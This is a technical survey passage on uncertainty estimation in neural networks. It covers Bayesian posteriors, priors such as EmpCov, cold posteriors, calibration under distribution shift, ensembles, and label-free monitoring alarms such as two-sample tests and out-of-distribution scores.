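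p(D | w) = p(D | w₋)

If the prior treats w_ij as independent of the other weights, it splits into p(w₋) × p(w_ij), and Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = [ p(D | w₋) × p(w₋) / p(D) ] × p(w_ij) = p(w₋ | D) × p(w_ij)

The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior. MAP training sets the weight to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a bell curve centred on zero.

The difference doesn't matter while the pixel stays black. But suppose 100 pixels were black throughout training, the prior standard deviation is 0.1, and a noisy camera now gives each of these pixels a value of 3 or −3. Each posterior draw multiplies these values by its own random weights, so a neuron's input changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100 × 3² × 0.1²) = 3 across draws. The MAP network multiplies these values by zero, so its predictions don't change.

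In a linear model, averaging over the draws would cancel these changes and leave only a wider interval. But many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative inputs with zero. A neuron whose input should be 0 would output about 1.2 on average instead of 0, and the error would carry into the next layer.

The lemma also implies that if any weighted sum of pixels is constant across the training images, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the sum must be constant across all the patches that the filters cover.

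Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation and found that, in directions where the MNIST images hardly varied, the HMC draws matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise in the 50 directions with the least variation harmed the Bayesian predictions but not the MAP ones. Noise in the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

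Taking more draws didn't solve the problem. On MNIST digits with altered brightness, a fully connected network got about 24% right with 10 draws and 23% with 1,200, compared with 51% for the MAP network.

Methods that need less computation mostly avoid the problem because they stay close to MAP. An ensemble, for example, averages several networks that all have near-zero weights on the dead pixels. Mean-field inference can reproduce the prior for a single dead pixel, but it gives each weight an independent bell curve, so it can't fully represent the more general dependencies. With Gaussian noise on MNIST, the MAP network scored 71%, mean-field inference 63% and HMC 43%.

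### What the checks would find

Most of the statistical checks would not flag the weight on a dead pixel. The weight's true posterior equals its prior, so accurate chains would agree on it and simulation-based calibration would give a flat histogram. Posterior predictive and leave-one-out checks can't detect it either, because the weight doesn't affect any prediction on the available images.

Measuring sensitivity to the prior on ordinary data is also misleading. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances gave strong results on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and that three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on IMDB. Yet the prior completely determines how a Bayesian network responds when a pixel that was zero in every training image takes a different value.

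A sensitivity check on each weight would show that the dead-pixel weights follow their prior. But in the HMC runs, most weights had a posterior about as wide as their prior, so this check would flag most of the network. A more useful check, which requires no labels, would find directions in which the training inputs barely vary and compare new inputs with the training inputs along those directions.

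Draws with different random weights can give different predictions, which lowers the average confidence, so the failure isn't always silent. In tests with a smaller network on corrupted CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network had a lower calibration error on average than the MAP network. Its error was still much higher than an ensemble's under heavy corruption, and higher than the MAP network's under the most severe pixelation and impulse noise.

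### How far better priors helped

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer called EmpCov:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions where the inputs vary a lot and very narrow in the others, so weights on dead pixels stay close to zero.

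EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and with impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It also helped a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, making both competitive with ensembles. But it barely helped the MNIST convolutional network on images with fog or increased brightness, which shift the average pixel value. Adding c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights.

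A second prior, SumFilter, therefore keeps that sum close to zero. The network with this prior matched or beat MAP on all but two of the standard MNIST corruptions. SumFilter didn't help with Gaussian noise, and the CIFAR-10 network with EmpCov still did worse than MAP on low-contrast images.

EmpCov can also reduce accuracy. In one test, ten pixels encoded the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. A fully connected network scored 90.8% with the standard prior and 87.0% with EmpCov, which allows large weights on those pixels because their values vary so much in the training images. Each prior helps with some kinds of change between training and test data, so choosing between them requires some idea of which changes to expect.

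### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and uses the spread of the outputs as uncertainty, can fail in the opposite way. Foong and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, neither method can report much higher uncertainty in certain gaps between clusters of training data. For mean-field inference, suppose p and q are on opposite sides of the centre of the input space, on a line through it, and r is a point on that line closer to the centre than either. Then the variance V of the output f satisfies

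V[f(r)] ≤ V[f(p)] + V[f(q)]

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.14 at r, however far apart the clusters are. The limit is even tighter for the version of dropout analysed, whose variance between any two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

The reason is that both methods treat the output weights as independent. With the first layer fixed, the variance is

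V[f(x)] = Σ V[w_i] × h_i(x)² + V[b]

where h_i(x) is the output of neuron i, w_i is its output weight and b is a constant. Along any line, each h_i(x)² is flat at zero on one side and curves upwards on the other. A sum of such curves can't have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms that could produce one. Mean-field inference also has a random first layer, and the proof places a separate limit on the variance from that.

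HMC and a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide network both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters. The limit therefore comes from the approximation, and a better prior or optimizer can't remove it.

Networks with two or more hidden layers can in theory represent the right pattern, but in these experiments training didn't produce it. The reported standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters themselves. Even when Foong and colleagues started from a solution with the right pattern, further training removed it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of depth, with an example in which a mean-field network with three hidden layers showed significant uncertainty in the gap, though still less than HMC.

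A test on held-out data can miss this problem if none of the data fall in the gap. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference did well on a standard set of regression problems but could fail catastrophically on a version with test points between regions of training data.

The missing uncertainty matters when a system uses its uncertainty estimates to choose which examples to have labelled. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples from a dataset on naval propulsion, and each model then requested 50 more labels, always for the example with the highest reported uncertainty. The Gaussian process reached a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when it requested labels at random. A mean-field network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random requests. Always predicting the average would give an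 error of about 1. The network had requested no labels from the clusters closest to the centre.

### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks often predict better when someone artificially sharpens the posterior. They did this with a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) × p(w) ]^(1/T)

Setting a posterior's temperature to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lowering it gives a cold posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights. "How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" reports experiments in which the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Comparing predictions at different temperatures is a useful diagnostic, because a sound model with an accurate posterior shouldn't predict better at a lower temperature. However, the test requires labels and doesn't show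 what is wrong.

One cause is data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the original code on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, cooling lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that a naive implementation of augmentation undercounts the training data, so the posterior gives the data too little weight. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that changing the temperature can approximately correct this error.

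Data augmentation only partly explains the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models that handle augmentation in a principled way, and cooling still helped. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, 2021) shows that augmentation, artificial curation of the dataset and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, so Noci doesn't expect a simple fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the common factor is underfitting, meaning the ordinary posterior doesn't fit the data closely enough.

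The effect of cooling also depends on the approximation method. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven methods on three image datasets without augmentation, using up to four families of priors. The choice of prior made little difference. Cooling had a pronounced effect with mean-field inference and a mixed effect with the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the MAP weights. Cooling mattered less for methods that maintain a group of networks and push them apart.

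For the mean-field result, Cheng and colleagues cite *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026), which reports that the method can make predictions too uncertain even though it makes the weights too certain. The earlier example of two parameters, each with a posterior variance of 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose they are weights with a correlation of −0.9 instead of 0.9, because the data determine their sum better than their difference. The mean-field fit again gives each a variance of 0.19.

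| | Correct posterior | Mean-field fit | Mean-field fit, T = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sum | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| Variance of the difference | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

If predictions on familiar inputs depend on the sum, the fit is underconfident on those inputs, and cooling corrects it. But if the prediction on an unfamiliar input depends on the difference, the fit's variance is already a tenth of the correct value, and cooling reduces it to about a nineteenth. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on held-out data before spending much effort on simple priors. This tuning can improve results on data similar to the held-out set while making the uncertainty estimates worse on other data.

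Conversely, a posterior that doesn't need cooling can still fail after a shift. In the HMC tests on IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the posterior at T = 1 beat an ensemble on ordinary images but failed on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that cooling helped with some kinds of noise on MNIST but made results worse on images with altered brightness or added stripes.

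### Recent use of the checks

Recent studies mainly use R̂, with mixed results for weights. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found reasonably good mixing in a network's outputs and weaker mixing in its weights. Changes to the sampler generally improved the weight diagnostics but did not appreciably affect the predictions. In *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling* (2025), R̂ was close to 1 for the full networks and somewhat higher after the researchers removed many weights and resampled for only 1,000 iterations.

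*Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) studies networks in which only some of the weights have a posterior. R̂ was between 1.0 and 1.1 for 95–99% of these weights, depending on the dataset. The paper proposes an automatic check for laboratories in which an AI system chooses the experiments. If more than 10% of the weights have an R̂ outside the acceptable range, the system takes steps to improve convergence. The check could detect a broken sampling run, but it doesn't test whether the model suits the next experiment.

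The checks work better when only the last layer is Bayesian. Because the earlier layers are fixed, neurons can't swap positions, and R̂ on the remaining weights is easier to interpret. Each refit also takes much less compute, which makes simulation-based calibration more practical. But the posterior leaves out any uncertainty about the earlier layers, including the first-layer weights on dead pixels, which have single values as in a MAP network. If those layers produce similar features for a streak from an old camera and for disease, every draw receives the same misleading input.

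| Check | What it needs in a network | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | Draws from the prior and some inputs | A common default prior can make outputs vary about 1,000 times too much |
| R̂ on weights | Several chains | Some values are very high even when most predictions agree |
| R̂ on predictions | Several chains and unlabelled inputs | Mostly below 1.1 on ordinary test data, for a posterior that failed on corrupted images |
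| k̂ on weights | A fitted approximation and its density | In the worked example, a nearly perfect fit to a million weights fails |
| Simulation-based calibration | Hundreds or thousands of refits | Too expensive with long HMC runs, but more practical for a last layer |
| Sensitivity to the prior | Refits with different priors, and labels to compare accuracy | Little effect on ordinary data, even though dead-pixel weights follow the prior exactly |
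| Test on similar held-out data | Labels | HMC did best, and mean-field inference also did well on standard regression problems |
| Test on corrupted data or gaps | Labels from those conditions | Exposed the failures of both HMC and mean-field inference |
| Change of temperature | Refits at several temperatures, and labels | Reveals a problem with the model, the data handling or the approximation, but not which |

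## How neural-network uncertainty behaves when the data change

Most neural networks in use have no posterior over their weights and estimate uncertainty with simpler methods. Researchers have measured how these methods behave on data unlike the training data.

### Four common estimates

A classifier's last layer computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

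p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is normally 1, and the highest probability is the network's confidence. At that setting, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Temperature scaling changes T after training. Developers pick the value that gives the correct answers the highest total log probability on held-out data. At T = 2, the same three scores give 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, the order of the confidences also stays the same, so AUROC can't improve. (This temperature acts on the network's outputs, whereas the one in a cold posterior acts on the distribution of its weights.)

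Dropout, which switches off random neurons, is normally a training technique. If developers leave it on afterwards, each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, ran 30 passes per image and measured their disagreement by mutual information:

MI = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. If every pass gives 50%, the mutual information is zero because the predictions don't differ between passes. If half the passes give 99% and the other half give 1%, the average is still 50%, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

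A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. Disagreement among the copies lowers the ensemble's confidence. If three of five copies give a class 95% and the other two give it 20%, the ensemble gives it 65%. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network, both in training and in use.

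### Confidence far from the training data

A network with ReLU neurons divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction:

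1. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. In that region, each score changes at a constant rate.
3. The class whose score grows fastest pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

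Suppose a network predicts whether a lump is malignant from its diameter d in centimetres. The network was trained on lumps of 1 to 4 cm, and for any lump of 1 cm or more, its score for "malignant" minus its score for "benign" equals d − 2.

| Diameter entered | Score gap | Probability of "malignant" | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% |
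| 30 | 28 | Above 99.999% | Above 99.999% |

If someone enters the size of a 1 cm lump in millimetres instead of centimetres, the network switches from 73% confidence in "benign" to 99.97% confidence in "malignant". Raising the temperature only means that inputs must be further from the training data before the network becomes overconfident. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers doesn't catch the error either, because the confidence is high.

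An ensemble can fail in the same way. Suppose the members' score gaps range from 0.8 × (d − 2) to 1.2 × (d − 2). At 3 cm, their probabilities range from 69% to 77%. At 10 cm, they range from 99.8% to 99.99%, so the members agree more closely at 10 cm, where they have no data, than at 3 cm.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features, then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models, including standard ensembles, became more confident as the values became more extreme, though two Bayesian variants did not. They also left whole patient groups out of training, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment. The models were clearly more uncertain only about newborns, the group that differed most from the rest.

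Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues still found noise images that networks classified with high confidence. They reduced the problem by training networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the most confidently classified ones that a search could find near each original one. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

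People can also deliberately alter inputs to change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Confidence depends on the input, just as the answer does, so an attacker can search for small changes that raise or lower it. An overseer who monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong, even if the confidences no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration on ordinary data doesn't protect against this, because ordinary data don't contain such inputs.

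### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested plain networks, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and versions that applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The data included images, newsgroup posts, advertising records and bacterial DNA.

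The main image tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, making 80 settings. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) at three points in the ranking of those settings. A quarter of the settings had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
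|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

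Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to corrupted data. Temperature scaling degraded most clearly. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile error was smaller than the ensemble's, but its upper-quartile error was much larger. Temperature scaling fits a single number to ordinary data, and that number stays fixed when the inputs change.

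Temperature scaling still beat the plain network on both image sets, but it did worse on the advertising data, where the researchers simulated change by replacing some categories, such as an advertiser's code, with random ones. Recalibrating on ordinary data had made the estimates less reliable there, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

Ensembles did best on most measures, but dropout had a lower median expected calibration error on the advertising data (0.085 against 0.100 for ensembles). Mean-field inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems.

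Ensembles of about five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better. Ovadia and colleagues also found that single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so size alone probably doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. However, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes much of the apparent advantage to the extra training computation, and recommends comparing methods using equal computation.

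Even the best method had large errors on inputs from unknown classes. In the DNA test, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria were also tested on sequences from 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Larger pretrained models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on ordinary images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% vs. 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 vs. 0.038).

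Under distribution shift, the order of the recent and older models by expected calibration error (ECE) reversed. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the recent models' initial underconfidence.

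Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration on ordinary images but worsen it when the data shift. Suppose a model is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers both to 70%, so that the model looks well calibrated. If its developers had first used temperature scaling to raise its confidence to 86% on ordinary images, its confidence on the shifted images might be 80%, which is 10 points too high. Hekler and colleagues observed this reversal in EVA, a recent model. Temperature scaling helped under mild corruption but increased expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 at the fourth corruption intensity and 0.034 at the fifth.

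The improvement therefore comes partly from two errors cancelling. A shift can offset a model's underconfidence, or go further and make the model overconfident. The results also depended on the type of image. In four biomedical datasets, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, with real changes such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining, not the models' size. Ensembles of three models still helped, and ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results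 overall.

For single models, the most effective adjustment was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This helped even with mammograms and tissue slides, but it often made calibration worse on ordinary data, probably because it lowers confidence on all inputs. Ensembles had a similar trade-off. Recalibrating each member before averaging worked better under shift, while recalibrating the average often worked better on ordinary data. Developers who don't know how large a shift to expect have no clear way to choose how much underconfidence to build in.

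Newer recalibration methods have had mixed results. *TrustMix* (2026) recalibrates using only ordinary data and had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE under the strongest corruptions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its log probability improved less consistently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling barely changed the ECE of satellite-image models under cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Ensembles helped somewhat, and replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

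### Whether uncertainty finds the errors

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that a model's uncertainty estimates identify its wrong predictions. In materials science, researchers use neural networks called interatomic potentials to predict the forces and energies of atoms, because exact quantum calculations are slow. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) audited several of these networks. One of them, used alone to screen 25,000 materials, missed 93% of the stable ones.

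Basu and Chakraborty moved the atoms in each of 200 materials very slightly, five times, and used the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty. Its correlation with failure was 0.039, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.58). A sample of 200 is large enough to rule out all but a weak relationship. Among the 50 materials with the highest uncertainty, the correlation was −0.14, so higher uncertainty went with slightly fewer failures.

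This kind of uncertainty measures how sensitive a prediction is to small movements. If the network is wrong about a whole chemical family, it can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. The test doesn't show that an ensemble would also have missed the failures.

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They compared eight uncertainty measures, including the probability of the chosen option and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Then they replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer.

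Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose. For GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy fell by 12.3 points and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 11.5 to 13.0 points, depending on the measure, so its confidence had hardly changed. These models are weaker than the current best ones, so newer models may handle the missing option better.

Uncertainty also tended to be least useful where the models made the most mistakes. The most accurate model got 69% of questions about MRI scans right, but only 32% of those about tissue slides. On the tissue slides, no uncertainty measure had an AUROC much above 0.6. The pattern reversed for one model and measure.

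This model's original uncertainty partly predicted which of its initially correct answers would become wrong. The best measure did so with an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers added a "none" option and kept the right one, and 0.65 when they removed the right option.

In one study, uncertainty estimates degraded less than accuracy. Maganti trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs, then added noise and blur. The strong shift also reduced the resolution. The Dice score measures the overlap between the marked and true vessels, and 1 is a perfect match. The AUROC measures how well dropout uncertainty separated wrong pixels from right ones. The last column shows how much the error rate on the remaining pixels fell after the most uncertain ones were handed to a person.

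| Shift | Dice score | AUROC of uncertainty | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under strong shift, the AUROC's margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing fell from 0.265 to 0.155, or by about 42%. Maganti describes the fall as only 14% by comparing the full AUROC values. The practical benefit also fell sharply, and it was lowest under the mild shift. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 test images. Even without any shift, the AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.83 in cross-validation.

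Real changes in the data did less damage. On two retinal datasets from other sources, one of them from children, the Dice score fell from 0.79 to 0.73, while the AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. Most errors there were probably still at vessel edges and thin vessels, where the network's uncertainty was already high. Maganti warns that any rule based on uncertainty will still miss a thin vessel that the network marks as background with high confidence.

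### How disagreement can vanish

Ensemble members that share an architecture and training data can make the same mistakes, and giving them different random starting weights doesn't fill gaps in the data. Mixing architectures can produce more disagreement. Basu and Chakraborty compared three networks with different architectures, all trained on the same materials database. The forces they predicted for 5,000 materials had pairwise correlations of 0.13, 0.10 and −0.01. However, the atoms in this test were in artificial positions, so the networks may disagree much less in normal use.

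Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement can also shrink because each member of an ensemble is itself an average. Suppose that on an unfamiliar image, the probability that a network gives to one class varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.3. If 24 networks are split into two groups of 12 and each group is averaged, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 / √12, or about 0.09. The two groups disagree much less than single networks do, even though averaging adds no information about the image.

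The total disagreement has only moved:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, the first term on the right approaches zero. Someone who sees only the group averages would conclude there is almost no epistemic uncertainty.

This follows from averaging, but Kirsch also hypothesizes that a wide neural network works like one of these groups, because its layers combine the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. A related theory predicts that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks learn the same function whatever their starting weights, so their predictions would not differ.

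Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them images of house numbers, which belong to none of the dataset's classes. As the networks were combined into larger groups, the mutual information between groups fell and became slightly worse at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

To test the hypothesis about width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and made their inner layers up to 64 times wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the networks in each ensemble disagreed less, even on pictures of clothing, which have no correct digit. It is therefore hard to explain the drop in disagreement by saying the wider networks had learned more about the images.

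The uncertainty still ranked the images well, however, and its AUROC for separating clothing from digits improved slightly with width. But Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath, which found that the ranking deteriorated markedly in wider networks on CIFAR-10. Even where the ranking remains good, an alarm that triggers at a fixed level of disagreement would need a new threshold for each network size.

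Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by selecting ten different subsets of the weights in one wide digit network. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could make wide networks agree. The recovered ensemble separated clothing from digits less well than the original network's softmax probabilities did.

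## Alarms that need no correct answers

Until correct answers arrive, an overseer can only compare new inputs and outputs with older ones from a time when the system worked well. Most such alarms reduce a batch of data to one number and go off when that number crosses a threshold. The overseer normally sets the threshold so that a small share of batches that resemble the older data, often 5%, trigger the alarm by chance. At 5%, checking one batch a day produces about 18 false alarms a year.

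### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares a new batch with an old one. A common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes one measurement, such as the sharpness of a scan, and computes

D = max over s of | F_old(s) − F_new(s) |

where F(s) is the share of a batch with a value of s or less. With 100 scans in each batch, a D above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level.

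Images have too many pixels to test one by one, so black-box shift detection runs the test on the classifier's output probabilities. A classifier two-sample test instead trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, and raises the alarm if that model does better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen.

With enough data, these tests flag changes that make no difference to the classifier. Suppose new scans are brighter by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is harmless. A test of average brightness flags this about 6% of the time with batches of 100 and about 94% with batches of 10,000. Small batches can miss changes that do matter. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches generally improve detection but delay the alarm, because the system has to wait for them to fill.

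Harmful changes can also affect something the test doesn't measure. At the clinic with the old camera, a sharpness test would flag the blur, which the graded classifier's confidence already reflects, but it would miss the streak.

Researchers have seen both kinds of error on real data. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), a classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes it was trained on. With batches of 50 photographs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, black-box shift detection flagged the change only 12% of the time and a classifier two-sample test 4% of the time. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the performance of a model that predicts deaths in hospital hardly changed over several years, but tests that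 measure the distance between old and new data flagged the later records heavily.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers still use measures of input change as stand-ins for lost performance, although the two are only weakly correlated.

Testing how the model uses its inputs can reduce irrelevant alarms. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. A feature that the model ignores gets a value of zero, so a change in that feature doesn't trigger the alarm. Mougan Navarro reports that this method is more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than tests on the data. But the values depend only on the model and its inputs, so they stay the same if new treatment guidelines change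 the correct answers.

### Scoring single inputs

An out-of-distribution score measures how foreign one input looks, so an overseer can set aside a single scan without waiting for a batch. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, with a low value taken as a sign of a foreign input. Another uses the features e(x) that the network computes just before its last layer:

distance(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

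This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, where μ_c is the average of the training features for class c and Σ describes how the features vary.

Even a good score produces mostly false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scans are foreign, and the threshold flags 8 of them and 5% of the familiar scans. The overseer then gets about 500 false alarms and 8 real ones.

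Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better thresholds or larger models can't fix these scores. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes, and an unfamiliar input may not differ in those features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

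They also tested how much of the problem comes from the features. They fitted a simple classifier to the features that ImageNet-trained networks produced for both familiar and foreign images. A real detector couldn't do this because it doesn't have the foreign images in advance. Even this classifier couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder datasets. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

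Scores based on confidence also measure uncertainty about which familiar class an input belongs to, rather than whether it belongs to any of them. They flag an ambiguous image from a familiar class, which may still be useful to an overseer because an ambiguous scan deserves a second look. But they miss an image from outside those classes when the network classifies it confidently, and that mistake is the silent failure.

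Another approach is to train a model of the inputs themselves, which assigns each image a probability density. Images unlike the training data should get low densities, but Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

A foreign image can have a much higher density than the training images. Suppose training images have 1,000 independent, normally distributed pixels, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum is close to 1,000 for nearly every training image. A foreign, low-contrast image whose pixels have a standard deviation of 0.5 has a sum of about 250, so its density is about e³⁷⁵ times higher. Almost no training images fall near uniform grey, despite the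 high density there, because the region is so small. An alarm that flags unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch this image, but it would miss a foreign image with a sum of 1,000.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

An overseer may care more about how many answers are now wrong than about whether the data have changed. Average confidence is a good estimate of accuracy only if the confidence is right on average for the new data, which is what the overseer wants to check.

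Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence:

1. On old, labelled data that the model hasn't trained on, find its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these inputs with confidence below t equals the error rate.
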